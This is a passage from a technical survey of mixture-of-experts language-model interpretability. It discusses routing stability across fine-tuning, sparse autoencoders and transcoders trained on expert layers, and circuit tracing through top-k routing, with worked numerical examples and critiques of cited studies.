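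Zhou and colleagues found that most of the change came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. Across this stage, the rank correlation for neurons was 0.97 in OLMoE but 0.85 in Instella, another open model. For whole experts, it was 0.99 in OLMoE and 0.91 in Instella. After that, the median correlations for both neurons and experts exceeded 0.997. A description of an Instella expert written before supervised fine-tuning would therefore need checking afterwards, while one written just after it is more likely to remain accurate through the later stages.

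Part of this stability may come from how developers fine-tune. According to *Router Prior Bias* (2026), common toolkits now drop load balancing or stop training the router at this stage. If the router's weights are frozen, its choices can change only through changes in the residual stream. Routing can drift much further outside language models. In the forecasting models studied in *AME-TS* (2026), the consistency of a standard mixture's routing fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 during fine-tuning. How reinforcement learning affects language models' routing is less clear, because the OLMoE report's routing measurements cover only supervised and preference training.

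Labels for paths are more likely to become outdated during training than labels for single experts. If a token kept the same top expert with 90% probability in each of OLMoE's 16 layers, independently, it would keep its whole path only 19% of the time. A label based on what an expert writes to the residual stream can also fail while routing stays fixed, because the expert's neurons may have changed. Researchers could easily test how well labels last with OLMoE's public checkpoints, by labeling the experts halfway through training and scoring the same labels on the final model.

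## How can sparse dictionaries be trained on a mixture-of-experts model?

Researchers can train a sparse dictionary on the residual stream of a mixture-of-experts model the same way as on a dense model. In a controlled comparison on one layer, training a separate small dictionary for each expert gave better reconstructions of the experts' outputs, but the comparison did not test whether people could interpret the features. It is unclear how much a dictionary adds, because a mixture-of-experts layer can have nearly as many neurons as a typical dictionary has features.

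### Where to put the dictionary

| Dictionary | Reads | Rebuilds or predicts | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream | The stream | The stream | Which component wrote each feature |
| SAE on the layer's output | The gated sum of expert outputs | The same sum | Which expert contributed what |
| SAE on expert outputs | One expert's output | The same output | How the expert computed it |
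| Transcoder for the layer | The layer's input | The gated sum | Where routing ends and expert computation begins |
| Transcoder for an expert | The layer's input | One expert's output | Why the router chose the expert |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the residual stream covers everything present at a position, including the router's input, so Lasy and colleagues could use one to explain routing. But a feature in the stream may have come from any earlier layer.

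An SAE trained on an MoE layer's output covers only that layer, but it still mixes the experts' contributions together. In the four-expert example from earlier sections, a dictionary given only the total of 0.811 would have the same input if a single expert had produced all of it.

A transcoder for the whole layer has to imitate the router as well as the experts. Suppose the logits in the example are 2.0, 1.45, 1.45 and −1.0, so experts 2 and 3 tie for second place. The layer outputs 0.817 if expert 2 runs and −0.098 if expert 3 runs. A tiny change in the input can therefore move the output by 0.915, whereas the output of a plain ReLU transcoder changes continuously with its input. A transcoder that keeps only its largest features can also jump, but it would have to learn to jump where the router switches experts. The cross-layer transcoders described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*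 (2026) also predict contributions to later feed-forward layers, so they would have to imitate the later routers as well.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), any transcoder may also produce the right output by relying on shortcuts or memorised patterns instead of the layer's own computation, and then fail on unfamiliar text.

### What dictionaries on the residual stream capture

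Lasy's team trained SAEs on four layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, using 100 million tokens. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token, and training all four took about two hours on a single A100 GPU. The SAEs failed to reconstruct 0.7% of the variance in layer 3, 2.4% in layer 7, 6.4% in layer 11 and 21.8% in layer 15. About 4% of the features in layer 3 never activated on the evaluation text, compared with fewer than 1% in the other layers.

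For gpt-oss-20b, the team used public SAEs with 131,072 features, in versions with 64 or 128 active per token. They then trained a classifier for each expert to predict from the active features whether the router would select that expert.

| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | Variance missing, 64 active | Variance missing, 128 active | Routing F1, 64 active | Routing F1, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
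| 8 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 17.2% | 13.7% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 23.2% | 19.1% | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 14.6% | 11.7% | 0.77 | 0.79 |

These results suggest that ordinary SAE training works on mixtures of experts. They don't show whether the activations of such models are harder to reconstruct than those of dense models, because the team did not train comparable SAEs on a dense model.

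Lasy and colleagues suggest that poor reconstruction limits how well the features predict routing. Layer 16 fits this explanation, since it has the worst reconstruction and the weakest predictions, and both improve with more active features. The other layers don't fit it. Layer 4 has the best reconstruction but the second-lowest F1. With 128 active features, the correlation between missing variance and F1 across the five layers is only about −0.3, and without layer 16 it is positive, meaning that worse reconstruction goes with a higher F1.

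One possible reason is that the SAEs read the stream just before each layer's attention block, while the router reads it just after. Whatever attention adds can affect the router's choice without appearing in any feature. Total variance is also a coarse measure. If one expert's contribution made up 1% of the stream's variance, an SAE could lose it completely and still reconstruct 99% of the variance.

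### One small dictionary per expert

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained sparse dictionaries on individual experts. Their method, NR-SAE, uses the router's choice of experts to decide which dictionary features are available for each token.

They applied it to layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a 30-layer model from Google. Each layer has 128 routed experts, of which 8 run per token, and a shared expert that the method leaves out. Every routed expert gets its own bank of 512 features. When the router selects expert 76, bank 76 opens, and otherwise its features are unavailable. Each open bank keeps its four largest activations:

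$$\hat{y}_i = D_i\,\text{Top}_4\big(\text{ReLU}(A_i u + b_i)\big)$$

Here $A_i$ and $D_i$ are the bank's encoder and decoder matrices, and $\hat{y}_i$ is its estimate of the expert's output $y_i$. The input $u$ is $y_i$ in the SAE version and $x$, the input that all the selected experts share, in the transcoder version. A token can use 4,096 of the 65,536 stored features and selects at most 32 of them. The router stays frozen throughout.

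Training minimises the squared error on each expert's output, scaled by its gate weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum \lVert g_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i) \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g_i\,(y_i - \bar{y}) \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over all tokens and their eight selected experts, and $\bar{y}$ is the average output over all experts. The explained variance is 1 minus this ratio, so it is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting $\bar{y}$.

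Explained variance can be high even when the banks poorly reconstruct the outputs of experts that usually have low gate weights. Suppose two experts run, with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and outputs of 2 and 1, and $\bar{y}$ is 0. If the banks estimate 1.5 and 0, the error is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.13$ out of a total of $1.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 1.48$. The explained variance is 91%, although the second bank has reconstructed none of its expert's output.

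### Three controls

A set of dictionaries could score well because it stores many features, because it offers few candidates per token, or because any division into banks helps. Bistras and Johnson compared NR-SAE with three alternatives that also select up to 32 features per token. Two of them choose the bank by an expert's gate-weight rank, so whichever expert has the highest gate weight uses bank 1.

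| Layout | Banks × features | What determines the bank | Candidates per token | Explained variance, SAE | Explained variance, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 128 × 512 | The expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank banks | 8 × 8,192 | The expert's rank | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank banks | 8 × 512 | The expert's rank | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled banks | 128 × 512 | A new random assignment for each sequence | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

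The wide rank banks have as many parameters as NR-SAE, so its lead of 0.038 over them can't come from storing more features. The narrow rank banks have the same number of candidates per token as NR-SAE, so choosing from fewer candidates can't be the whole explanation for its advantage. The shuffled banks have the same architecture as NR-SAE but no lasting link between an expert and a bank, so dividing the features into 128 groups doesn't by itself explain the advantage either.

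We can learn little from the shuffled transcoder's very low score, because its task was almost impossible. All eight open banks receive the same $x$, and the random assignment prevents each bank from learning which expert it should predict. The rank banks can in principle infer this, since the router chose the experts based on the same stream.

The wide rank transcoder scored lower than the narrow one, though it could have matched that score by leaving its extra features unused. The lower score must therefore come from how the wide transcoder was trained or how it selects features, and this may also explain some of NR-SAE's 0.085 lead over it. The researchers used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule for every layout, and they say the wide banks might improve with their own tuning or longer training.

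All these results are averages over three random seeds. NR-SAE's worst seed beat every control's best, so random initialisation is unlikely to explain its advantage. However, the experiment covers only one layer of one model.

### How much data does each bank get?

Each run used 10 million tokens of web text. With 8 of 128 experts selected per token, a bank receives on average

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{8}{128} = 625{,}000$$

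expert outputs. Experts that the router selects less often receive fewer. A rank bank receives one output from every token, or 10 million in total, but the wide ones have 16 times as many features to train. Both NR-SAE and the wide rank banks therefore get about 1,200 outputs per feature, and neither has an overall advantage in data.

The OLMoE SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens. A run would need 1.6 billion tokens to give an average NR-SAE bank 100 million expert outputs, or 5.6 billion in a model that runs 16 of 896 experts, as Kimi K3 does.

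Training was also short, at 611 updates, so the comparison mainly measures how quickly each layout learns. NR-SAE's lead over the wide rank SAE grew from about 0.027 at 2 million tokens to 0.038 at 10 million, so the wide banks weren't catching up. But the learning rate was falling throughout, which would slow any later catch-up.

### What the expert's identity gives away

Part of NR-SAE's advantage comes from the size of the experts. Each expert has 704 hidden units and writes to a stream of 2,816 dimensions, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the total. When banks are chosen by expert, each bank has to cover only one such subspace, which is fixed before the dictionary is trained, whereas a rank bank has to cover the subspaces of all the experts that might appear at its rank.

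Any group of 704 neurons, even an arbitrary one, would have this property. Some of the lead could therefore exist even if the router had not divided the layer in a meaningful way, contrary to the paper's conclusion that a mixture of experts has already carved its computation "at useful joints". All three controls remove both the subspace and the expert's identity, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Bistras and Johnson point out this problem but do not measure how much of the lead it explains.

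A fairly simple test would be to project the rank banks' reconstructions onto the subspace of whichever expert ran. This would remove every error outside that subspace and give the rank banks the same information that an expert's own bank gets automatically. An expert's own bank can also easily learn that expert's average output, by keeping one feature active most of the time. A baseline that predicted only these averages would show how much this helps.

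Another baseline, which Bistras and Johnson propose but have not run, keeps only the four of the expert's own 704 neurons that contribute most to its output. It needs no training. If all the neurons contributed equally and in perpendicular directions, the top four would account for only 4/704, or 0.6%, of the output's squared length. If a few neurons usually dominated, the approximation might match or beat the banks. They note that the comparison isn't exact, because this baseline chooses from 704 candidates instead of 512 and allows negative activations. Using it in place of the transcoder would also require running the expert it approximates.

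### Better reconstruction, unknown meaning

The comparison doesn't show that NR-SAE's features are interpretable. Bistras and Johnson did not label any features, switch any off or measure whether the model still worked when reconstructions replaced the real expert outputs. They also scored each expert's output separately, so the explained variance doesn't determine how well the whole layer is reconstructed. If two experts' weighted errors are 1 and −1, they cancel when the layer adds the outputs, while errors of 1 and 1 add up to 2, but the explained variance is the same in both cases.

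Evidence from dense models suggests that reconstruction accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a replacement layer preserves the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, replaced feed-forward layers either with transcoders or with the layers' own most active neurons plus a small trained correction. The neuron-based replacement reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original.

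The researchers disclose two features of the procedure that could also have favoured NR-SAE. They had used the evaluation text while developing an earlier version of the method, and they reused earlier NR-SAE runs, whose results they already knew, instead of retraining NR-SAE alongside the controls. NR-SAE took 10% to 16% more accelerator time than the wide rank banks, although it had one sixteenth as many candidate features to score.

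### Dictionaries with routers of their own

The name "mixture-of-experts SAE" usually refers to an SAE with its own experts and router, not to one trained on a mixture-of-experts model. These designs are meant to reduce the compute that large dictionaries need, and researchers have mostly applied them to dense models. In Switch SAE, a 2025 design by Mudide and colleagues, a learned router sends each activation to one of several small autoencoders. Its experts are parts of the dictionary and don't correspond to components of the model under study, whereas each NR-SAE bank describes one of that model's experts.

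The main problem with dividing a dictionary in this way is duplication, because two banks that never see each other's inputs may learn the same feature. Xu, Tan and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) on GPT-2, a small dense model, by counting features whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another feature's. Duplication was high when the router chose one autoencoder per input and much lower when it chose at least two and they competed for the same active features. Rescaling the encoder weights to emphasise the differences between features reduced duplication further in most settings.

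The multi-expert design also reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs that used the same amount of computation. But matching the computation limited the ordinary SAEs to 768 features, no more than the number of dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream, while the multi-expert design had 24,576. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a divided dictionary beats an undivided one of the same size.

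Duplication is likely in NR-SAE too, though nobody has measured it. Its banks don't compete for active features, and *The Expert Strikes Back* used neuron probes whose results suggested that many experts in a layer can encode the same simple concept. A cosine threshold of 0.9 might miss this kind of duplication. For two random 704-dimensional subspaces of a 2,816-dimensional space, the most similar pair of directions has a cosine of about 0.87. Two banks could therefore each have a feature for nouns without the cosine between their output directions reaching 0.9. Comparing the texts that activate the features would be more reliable.

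A learned router over the same 128 banks would be a useful further control. If it did as well as Gemma's router, dividing a dictionary by the model's own choice of experts would be convenient but not especially effective.

Mixture of Decoders also puts routing inside the replacement, but it approximates a dense feed-forward layer instead of an activation. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, keep the layer's hidden activations $z$ dense and pass them through a few of many output matrices $W_n$, chosen by sparse coefficients $a_n$. Storing tens of thousands of separate matrices would be impractical, so every $W_n$ is a shared matrix $D$ whose output dimensions are rescaled by a vector $c_n$:

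$$\sum_n a_n W_n^\top z = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot \big(D^\top z\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If $D^\top z$ is (2, 3) and the only active unit has $a_n = 1$ and $c_n$ = (0.5, −1), the output is (1, −3). For GPT-2, 21,490 separate matrices would need about 51 billion parameters, while the whole factorised layer needs 38 million.

Each matrix can have the same rank as the original output matrix, so a few active units can produce a wide range of outputs, whereas an ordinary transcoder with 32 active features is limited to combinations of 32 directions. In four dense models with up to 3 billion parameters, Oldfield and colleagues report that their approximations were more accurate than those of transcoders at the same sparsity, with similar results on probing and steering tests. But each active unit acts on a dense $z$, so knowing which units are active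 leaves much of the computation unexplained.

### Does a mixture of experts need a dictionary?

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. Across 13 transcoders for dense models, neuron features usually accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers. Neuron features were also more likely than other features to reappear when the team retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

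A mixture-of-experts layer leaves a dictionary less room to find features other than the layer's own neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts and a shared one, each with 512 neurons, or 131,584 neurons in total. Neurons in current models can have positive or negative activations, and the researchers treat each sign as a separate feature, which gives 263,168 features. A typical transcoder for a model of this size would have almost as many, 262,144, so if it learned perfectly, it might simply reproduce the neurons.

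The team tested this by training transcoders on layer 26, with 32 active features per token. With random starting weights, 15.8% of the features closely matched a neuron (cosine similarity above 0.7), covering 25.6% of the layer's neurons. When the team started the input directions at those of actual neurons, 30.7% of the features matched, covering 44.0% of the neurons. This initialization makes it easier for the input directions to match, but the output directions started at zero, so the transcoder still had to learn them.

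The transcoders therefore neither reproduced the neurons nor clearly improved on them. The remaining 69% to 84% of features might be useful combinations of neurons or accidents of training. The researchers did not label them or test their effect on the model's output. Transcoders also struggle to recover neurons in general. When the team trained a copy of a dense Gemma 3 layer with the same architecture and width, the copy reproduced 97.7% of the output variance, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it.

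Routing may add to the difficulty by limiting the training data. This model runs 8 of 256 experts on each token, so a neuron in a routed expert can be active on only about 3% of tokens. In the transcoder with random starting weights, features were more likely to match neurons that were active more often, which is consistent with this explanation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, and say that for mixtures of experts this "practically means not using transcoders at all". This layer would need about 526,000 features to meet that minimum. They trained a transcoder with a million features for one layer of a dense model, so training one large enough for this layer is possible, but training one for each of the 40 layers would take a lot of compute. NR-SAE is far below the recommended size, since each bank has 512 features for an expert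 with 704 neurons. Each bank is a compressed summary of its expert, and it can't have a feature for every concept if the expert represents more concepts than it has neurons.

The main advantage of dictionaries is that they can pick out very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. In one comparison on a dense model, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that most activated the best neuron almost never did. The rate for neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B was 20.1%. Transcoders varied widely, however, and two that they tested on Qwen3-4B scored only 2.6% and 21.7%. Gemma 4's neurons may have scored higher than those in dense models partly because there were far more to choose from, a problem that also affected the neuron probes in an earlier section.

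In the dense-model results, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but across their full range the neurons responded to more unrelated things. Looking only at strong activations can therefore make neurons seem more interpretable than they are. For a first look at an expert, examining its most active neurons takes less work than training a dictionary. A dictionary is more likely to be worth training when the question involves weaker activations or concepts as narrow as a single phrase.

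## Can circuits be traced through a top-k routing decision?

Researchers can trace circuits through a mixture-of-experts model if they hold the choice of experts fixed, but the trace then can't show why the router chose those experts. Switching experts can also change the output abruptly, and the gradients that most tracing methods use don't capture this change. One recent method predicts part of it. Nobody seems to have published a graph that traces features into a router's decision and then through the experts it selects.

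### Attribution graphs in a dense model

A circuit is a set of features whose interactions produce some behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a widely used way to find circuits in dense models:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace all the feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.
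2. For the prompt under study, they added an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differed from the real feed-forward output. With these terms, the replacement reproduces the model's output exactly.
3. They froze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other position) and the divisors used in normalisation at their original values.
4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then pruned the weakest nodes and connections.

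Freezing makes everything between one feature and the next linear. If source $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the input to $t$ is the sum of its edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Two sources with activations of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 contribute 1.0 and −0.6, so $t$ receives 0.4. It is active only if its input exceeds a threshold.

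In one example, a small 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from there to features that promote "DAG". "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

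The graphs rely heavily on the error terms. Without them, the largest transcoder for this model matched the model's next-token prediction on only 50% of test prompts, although the test excluded tokens that were easy for the model to predict. The team therefore treats each graph as a hypothesis and tests it by changing features in the original model. During these tests, they also keep the attention patterns fixed.

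### What the gradient misses

A small change in the input changes attention patterns only slightly, while the top-k choice of experts stays exactly the same until an unselected expert's router score overtakes a selected one's.

In the four-expert layer from earlier sections, the logits are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, the first three experts output 1, 0.5 and −2, and two experts run. Suppose something raises expert 3's logit from 1.4 to 1.6. Up to 1.5, nothing happens. At 1.5, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the output jumps from 0.811 to −0.133. Between 1.5 and 1.6, expert 3's gate weight grows a little and the output falls further, to −0.204. The total change is

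$$0 - 0.944 - 0.071 = -1.015$$

At the starting point, the gradient with respect to expert 3's logit was zero because the expert was not selected, so a gradient-based method would assign that logit no influence.

If the layer normalises over all four experts without rescaling, the gradient is −0.147, which predicts a change of −0.029, but the actual change would be −0.737. The gradient has the right sign only because raising one probability lowers the others.

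Sampling the gradient at more points doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give the general result. If $f(t)$ is the output as an intervention goes from absent ($t = 0$) to complete ($t = 1$), and the experts change at points $\tau_j$ along the way, then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\right]$$

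The bracketed terms are the jumps. As the steps get finer, methods that sum gradients converge to the integral alone. In the example, the integral is −0.071, or 7% of the change.

### Freezing the routing

The simplest solution is to treat routing like attention and freeze it. If the selected experts and their gate weights stay fixed, each expert's output is multiplied by a constant. The layer is then the very wide feed-forward layer described at the start, with most of its units switched off. Researchers can trace through it using neurons or transcoder features, as in a dense model.

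The resulting graph correctly shows how the selected experts produced the output. But suppose expert 3's logit was 1.6 only because an earlier feature had added 0.2 to it. If that feature had no other effect on the layer, the graph would show no connection from it through the layer, even though removing it would have changed the output from −0.204 to 0.811. The feature would be missing for the same reason that "National" was missing from the acronym graph.

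Researchers must also define fixed routing precisely when they remove an expert. The table shows three ways of removing expert 2 in the original example.

| What the rest of the layer does | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its experts and gate weights | 0.622 | −0.189 |
| Rescales expert 1's gate weight to 1 | 1.000 | +0.189 |
| Runs expert 3 instead | −0.063 | −0.874 |

Expert 2 appears to raise the output under the first definition and lower it under the second. The third definition gives by far the largest effect, but most of that effect comes from expert 3. Two studies that use different definitions can therefore disagree about an expert's role in the same model and both be correct.

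### Looking for a fact in one expert

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used the first definition. They gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the logit for the correct answer, "Virginia", exceeded the logit for a wrong one, "Milan". They then added noise to the subject's embeddings, which damaged the model's recall, and restored parts of the noise-free run at the last token. The rescue score is how much of the lost logit difference the restoration recovered, in logit units.

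For a single expert, they calculated its gated output in both runs and added the difference to the noised run:

$$\delta_e = g_e E_e(x)\big|_{\text{clean}} - g_e E_e(x)\big|_{\text{noised}}$$

An expert's gated output is zero in any run where the router didn't select it. The team did not run a replacement expert or rescale the other gate weights. This definition covers only the patched layer, and later routers may select different experts than they did originally.

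They collected 256 facts for each model, used half to select a layer and an expert, and tested the selection on the other half. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they selected layer 44 and expert 69. Restoring the whole layer gave a rescue of 0.90. Restoring only expert 69 gave 0.46, which is 51% as much as the whole layer and 0.40 more than restoring other experts that had run in the same layer on the same prompt. They tried 25 combinations of data split and selection threshold and selected expert 69 every time.

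In control tests, expert 69 kept its advantage when compared with experts that had similar gate weights. Also scaling the patches to the same length reduced the advantage from 0.46 to 0.19, so the size of the expert's contribution explains more than half of the advantage, but not all of it. Patches from other facts had almost no effect (−0.03), so expert 69 was contributing something specific to each fact. However, its patch never made the correct answer the model's first choice.

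Expert 69 seems to mainly support recall of places, rather than facts in general. The average rescue was 1.24 for administrative locations and 1.07 for countries, but only 0.02 for genres and 0.04 for positions. Each average covers just six or seven facts, so this is only a hint. The expert also ran on 116 of the 128 test facts, whereas an average expert in this model runs on 6% of tokens. The selection rule favoured such widely used experts because it required them to run on at least half of the facts used for selection, so it would have excluded a narrower expert that mattered only for genres.

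In Mixtral-8x7B, the selected expert did worse than the expert that ran beside it. Lu and colleagues conclude that the pair matters rather than either expert alone, partly because restoring the pair beat restoring random pairs from the same layer by 0.30. But an expert that ran in neither the clean nor the noised run has a patch of exactly zero, so restoring it has no effect. At least 25 of the 27 alternative pairs include such an expert, except in the nine of 128 cases where the noise replaced both experts in the original pair. In a better comparison, limited to experts that had run at least once, the original pair's advantage was 0.18, based on 70 facts.

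The patches also combine two cases that a circuit analysis should separate. If both runs selected expert 69, $\delta_e$ reflects a change in the expert's output or its gate weight. If only the clean run selected it, $\delta_e$ is the expert's whole gated output, and the patch reverses part of a routing change. Splitting the results by whether the noised run selected the expert would show how much of the rescue came from each case.

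### From an attention head to an expert

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, also took the routing as given when they scored experts. A neuron's score is its effect on the log-probability of the correct answer, as with the Gated-LPI measure described earlier. This score can show which experts helped produce an answer, but not why the router selected them.

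One study intervened on both sides of a router in Qwen1.5-MoE. Suppressing one attention head in layer 19 reduced the average gate probability of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first. Forcing expert 59 in layer 20 to run brought the mean reciprocal rank to 85% of its original value. If the head was still suppressed, the expert restored about half of the loss.

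This is close to a small circuit through a router, in which a head affects the choice of expert and the expert affects the answer. But the paper doesn't report the results of suppressing other heads or forcing other experts. Suppressing any influential head might reduce the gate probabilities, and forcing some other expert might have helped as much as forcing expert 59.

The team also used integrated gradients to trace expert activations back to attention heads, and attributed 28% of the activations to specific heads. This method adds up gradients, so it misses any jump caused by a change of expert. One reported route runs from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, which is impossible unless the paper numbers attention and expert layers differently.

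In another experiment, Li and colleagues blocked the ten experts that each model used most for a given kind of fact and let the router choose others. For capital cities, the mean reciprocal rank fell 44% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 0.71 to 0.40, and 24% in OLMoE, from 1.0 to 0.76. The abstract mistakenly gives OLMoE's drop as 76%. On the other four kinds of fact in the main results, OLMoE's score fell more than Qwen's. For the languages of countries, it fell 29%, compared with 2% for Qwen. The researchers attribute Qwen's greater robustness to its depth and shared experts, though the two models differ in many other ways.

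### Neuron graphs in Gemma 4

The only attribution graphs in this section that cover entire mixture-of-experts models are in an appendix to Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder study, and they describe the graphs as preliminary. The nodes are individual neurons instead of transcoder features, so the graphs can show which experts' neurons mattered but have no node for the router's decision.

They built graphs for 23 short prompts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, covering code, arithmetic, facts, sequences and text in other languages. They then added up the influence of each expert's neurons. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when influence is more concentrated, averaged 0.92 within a layer. The average was 0.62 when they divided each neuron's influence equally among the eight routed experts running on that token. Two experts typically accounted for over half of a layer's routed influence.

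Some concentration is inevitable, because gate weights are unequal and pruning removes the less influential neurons. The pruned graphs had no routed neurons in the last five layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the calculation for layers with at least 20 routed neurons in every graph, and the gap was about as large (0.88 against 0.55). A better baseline would split the influence in proportion to gate weight instead of equally, which would show whether the top experts matter more than their weights suggest.

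They also inspected a few graphs by hand for Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base, which has 512 experts per layer, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which has 256. In many layers, one routed expert dominated, and its neurons tended to respond to similar themes. The neurons seemed polysemantic, and the researchers suggest that a feature may be a combination of a few neurons within one expert. If so, grouping neurons by expert would make the graphs easier to read. This is still a hypothesis, because it is based on only a few graphs and no measurements.

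In most layers of Gemma 4, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts together. Routed experts may matter less than expected, or, as the researchers also suggest, the graphs may assign influence incorrectly. For example, a routed expert could matter mainly by changing which experts later layers select, and a graph without router nodes can't represent that effect.

Shares of influence can also be misleading when components depend on each other, because they don't show that the model needs those components together. Li and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with different sets of experts and measured how often the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. The rate was 3% with only the shared expert, 0% with only the top routed expert, and 82% with both.

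### Letting a transcoder stand in for the router

A transcoder that predicts the whole layer's output avoids the need to freeze routing, because its features have to account for the router as well as the experts. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen (2025), lists a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b alongside those for dense models. Its documentation doesn't explain how this transcoder treats routers and experts, but it describes the library's transcoders as replacements for feed-forward layers, so this one probably predicts each layer's combined output.

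If so, a feature that changes the choice of experts can have edges in the graph. But the graph doesn't show whether the feature changed which experts ran or what they computed. The edges also depend on how the transcoder responds to small changes in its input, which may differ from how the model responds. In one layer of the dense model Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the derivatives of a transcoder and those of the layer it was trained to imitate. They have not published the same comparison for a mixture of experts, where sudden changes of expert would add another difficulty.

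Error terms can hide the problem. Suppose a transcoder for the four-expert layer outputs 0.3 whether expert 2 or expert 3 runs. On the original prompt, the error term is 0.511, so the graph reproduces the correct output of 0.811. If a researcher then changes an earlier feature so that expert 3 runs, the graph still predicts 0.811 because the error term stays the same, but the real output is −0.204. Error terms also have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what caused them.

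### Predicting a change of experts

Xu and colleagues explicitly model changes of expert to predict how replacing a selected expert with an unselected one affects a model's preference between two answers. They replaced experts in one, two or three layers at the last token of a multiple-choice question, and let the routers in other layers select experts freely.

Attribution patching, the standard shortcut, estimates the effect of a change from the gradient without running the changed model. A more accurate version also uses second derivatives. To this smooth estimate, the researchers add a correction:

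$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{smooth}} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

Both $S$ terms come from a simplified model of how the network responds. $S_{\text{free}}$ lets later routers choose new experts, while $S_{\text{fixed}}$ keeps the original experts but allows their gate weights to change. Their difference estimates the effect of changing experts.

The simplified model uses the router logits $s$ from the original run and the outputs of the experts, including some that were not selected. If an earlier change shifts the logits by $d$, it calculates how the gate weights $g$ respond beyond what their gradient $L$ predicts:

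$$r = g(s + d) - g(s) - L\,d$$

Suppose an earlier replacement raises expert 3's logit by 0.2 in the four-expert layer. With free routing, the gate weights change from (0.622, 0.378, 0, 0) to (0.599, 0, 0.401, 0). The gradient predicts no change, so $r$ is (−0.024, −0.378, 0.401, 0). Multiplying $r$ by the experts' outputs gives −1.015, exactly the change that the gradient missed. In a full network, the method passes this change on to the logits of later routers, which may then select different experts. With fixed routing, $r$ is zero.

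The method is exact in this example because each expert's output stays constant. In a real model, the outputs change with the input, so the method is only approximate.

The researchers tested it on 158 questions from three benchmarks, with 13 replacements or combinations of replacements per question. The table gives the average prediction error in logits. The first error column gives the error from always predicting no effect.

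| Model and benchmark | No effect | Attribution patching | Second derivatives, five steps | With expert changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0676 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0557 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, HLE | 0.0768 | 0.0357 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1478 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0975 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 |
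| Gemma4-26B-A4B, HLE | 0.2757 | 0.1031 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 |

Compared with attribution patching, the method reduced the error by 63% to 67% in Qwen and 51% to 59% in Gemma. The reductions of 60% and 47% in the abstract are relative to the five-step method and apply only to MMLU-Pro. For Gemma on HLE, the reduction relative to the five-step method was 22%, with fairly large uncertainty.

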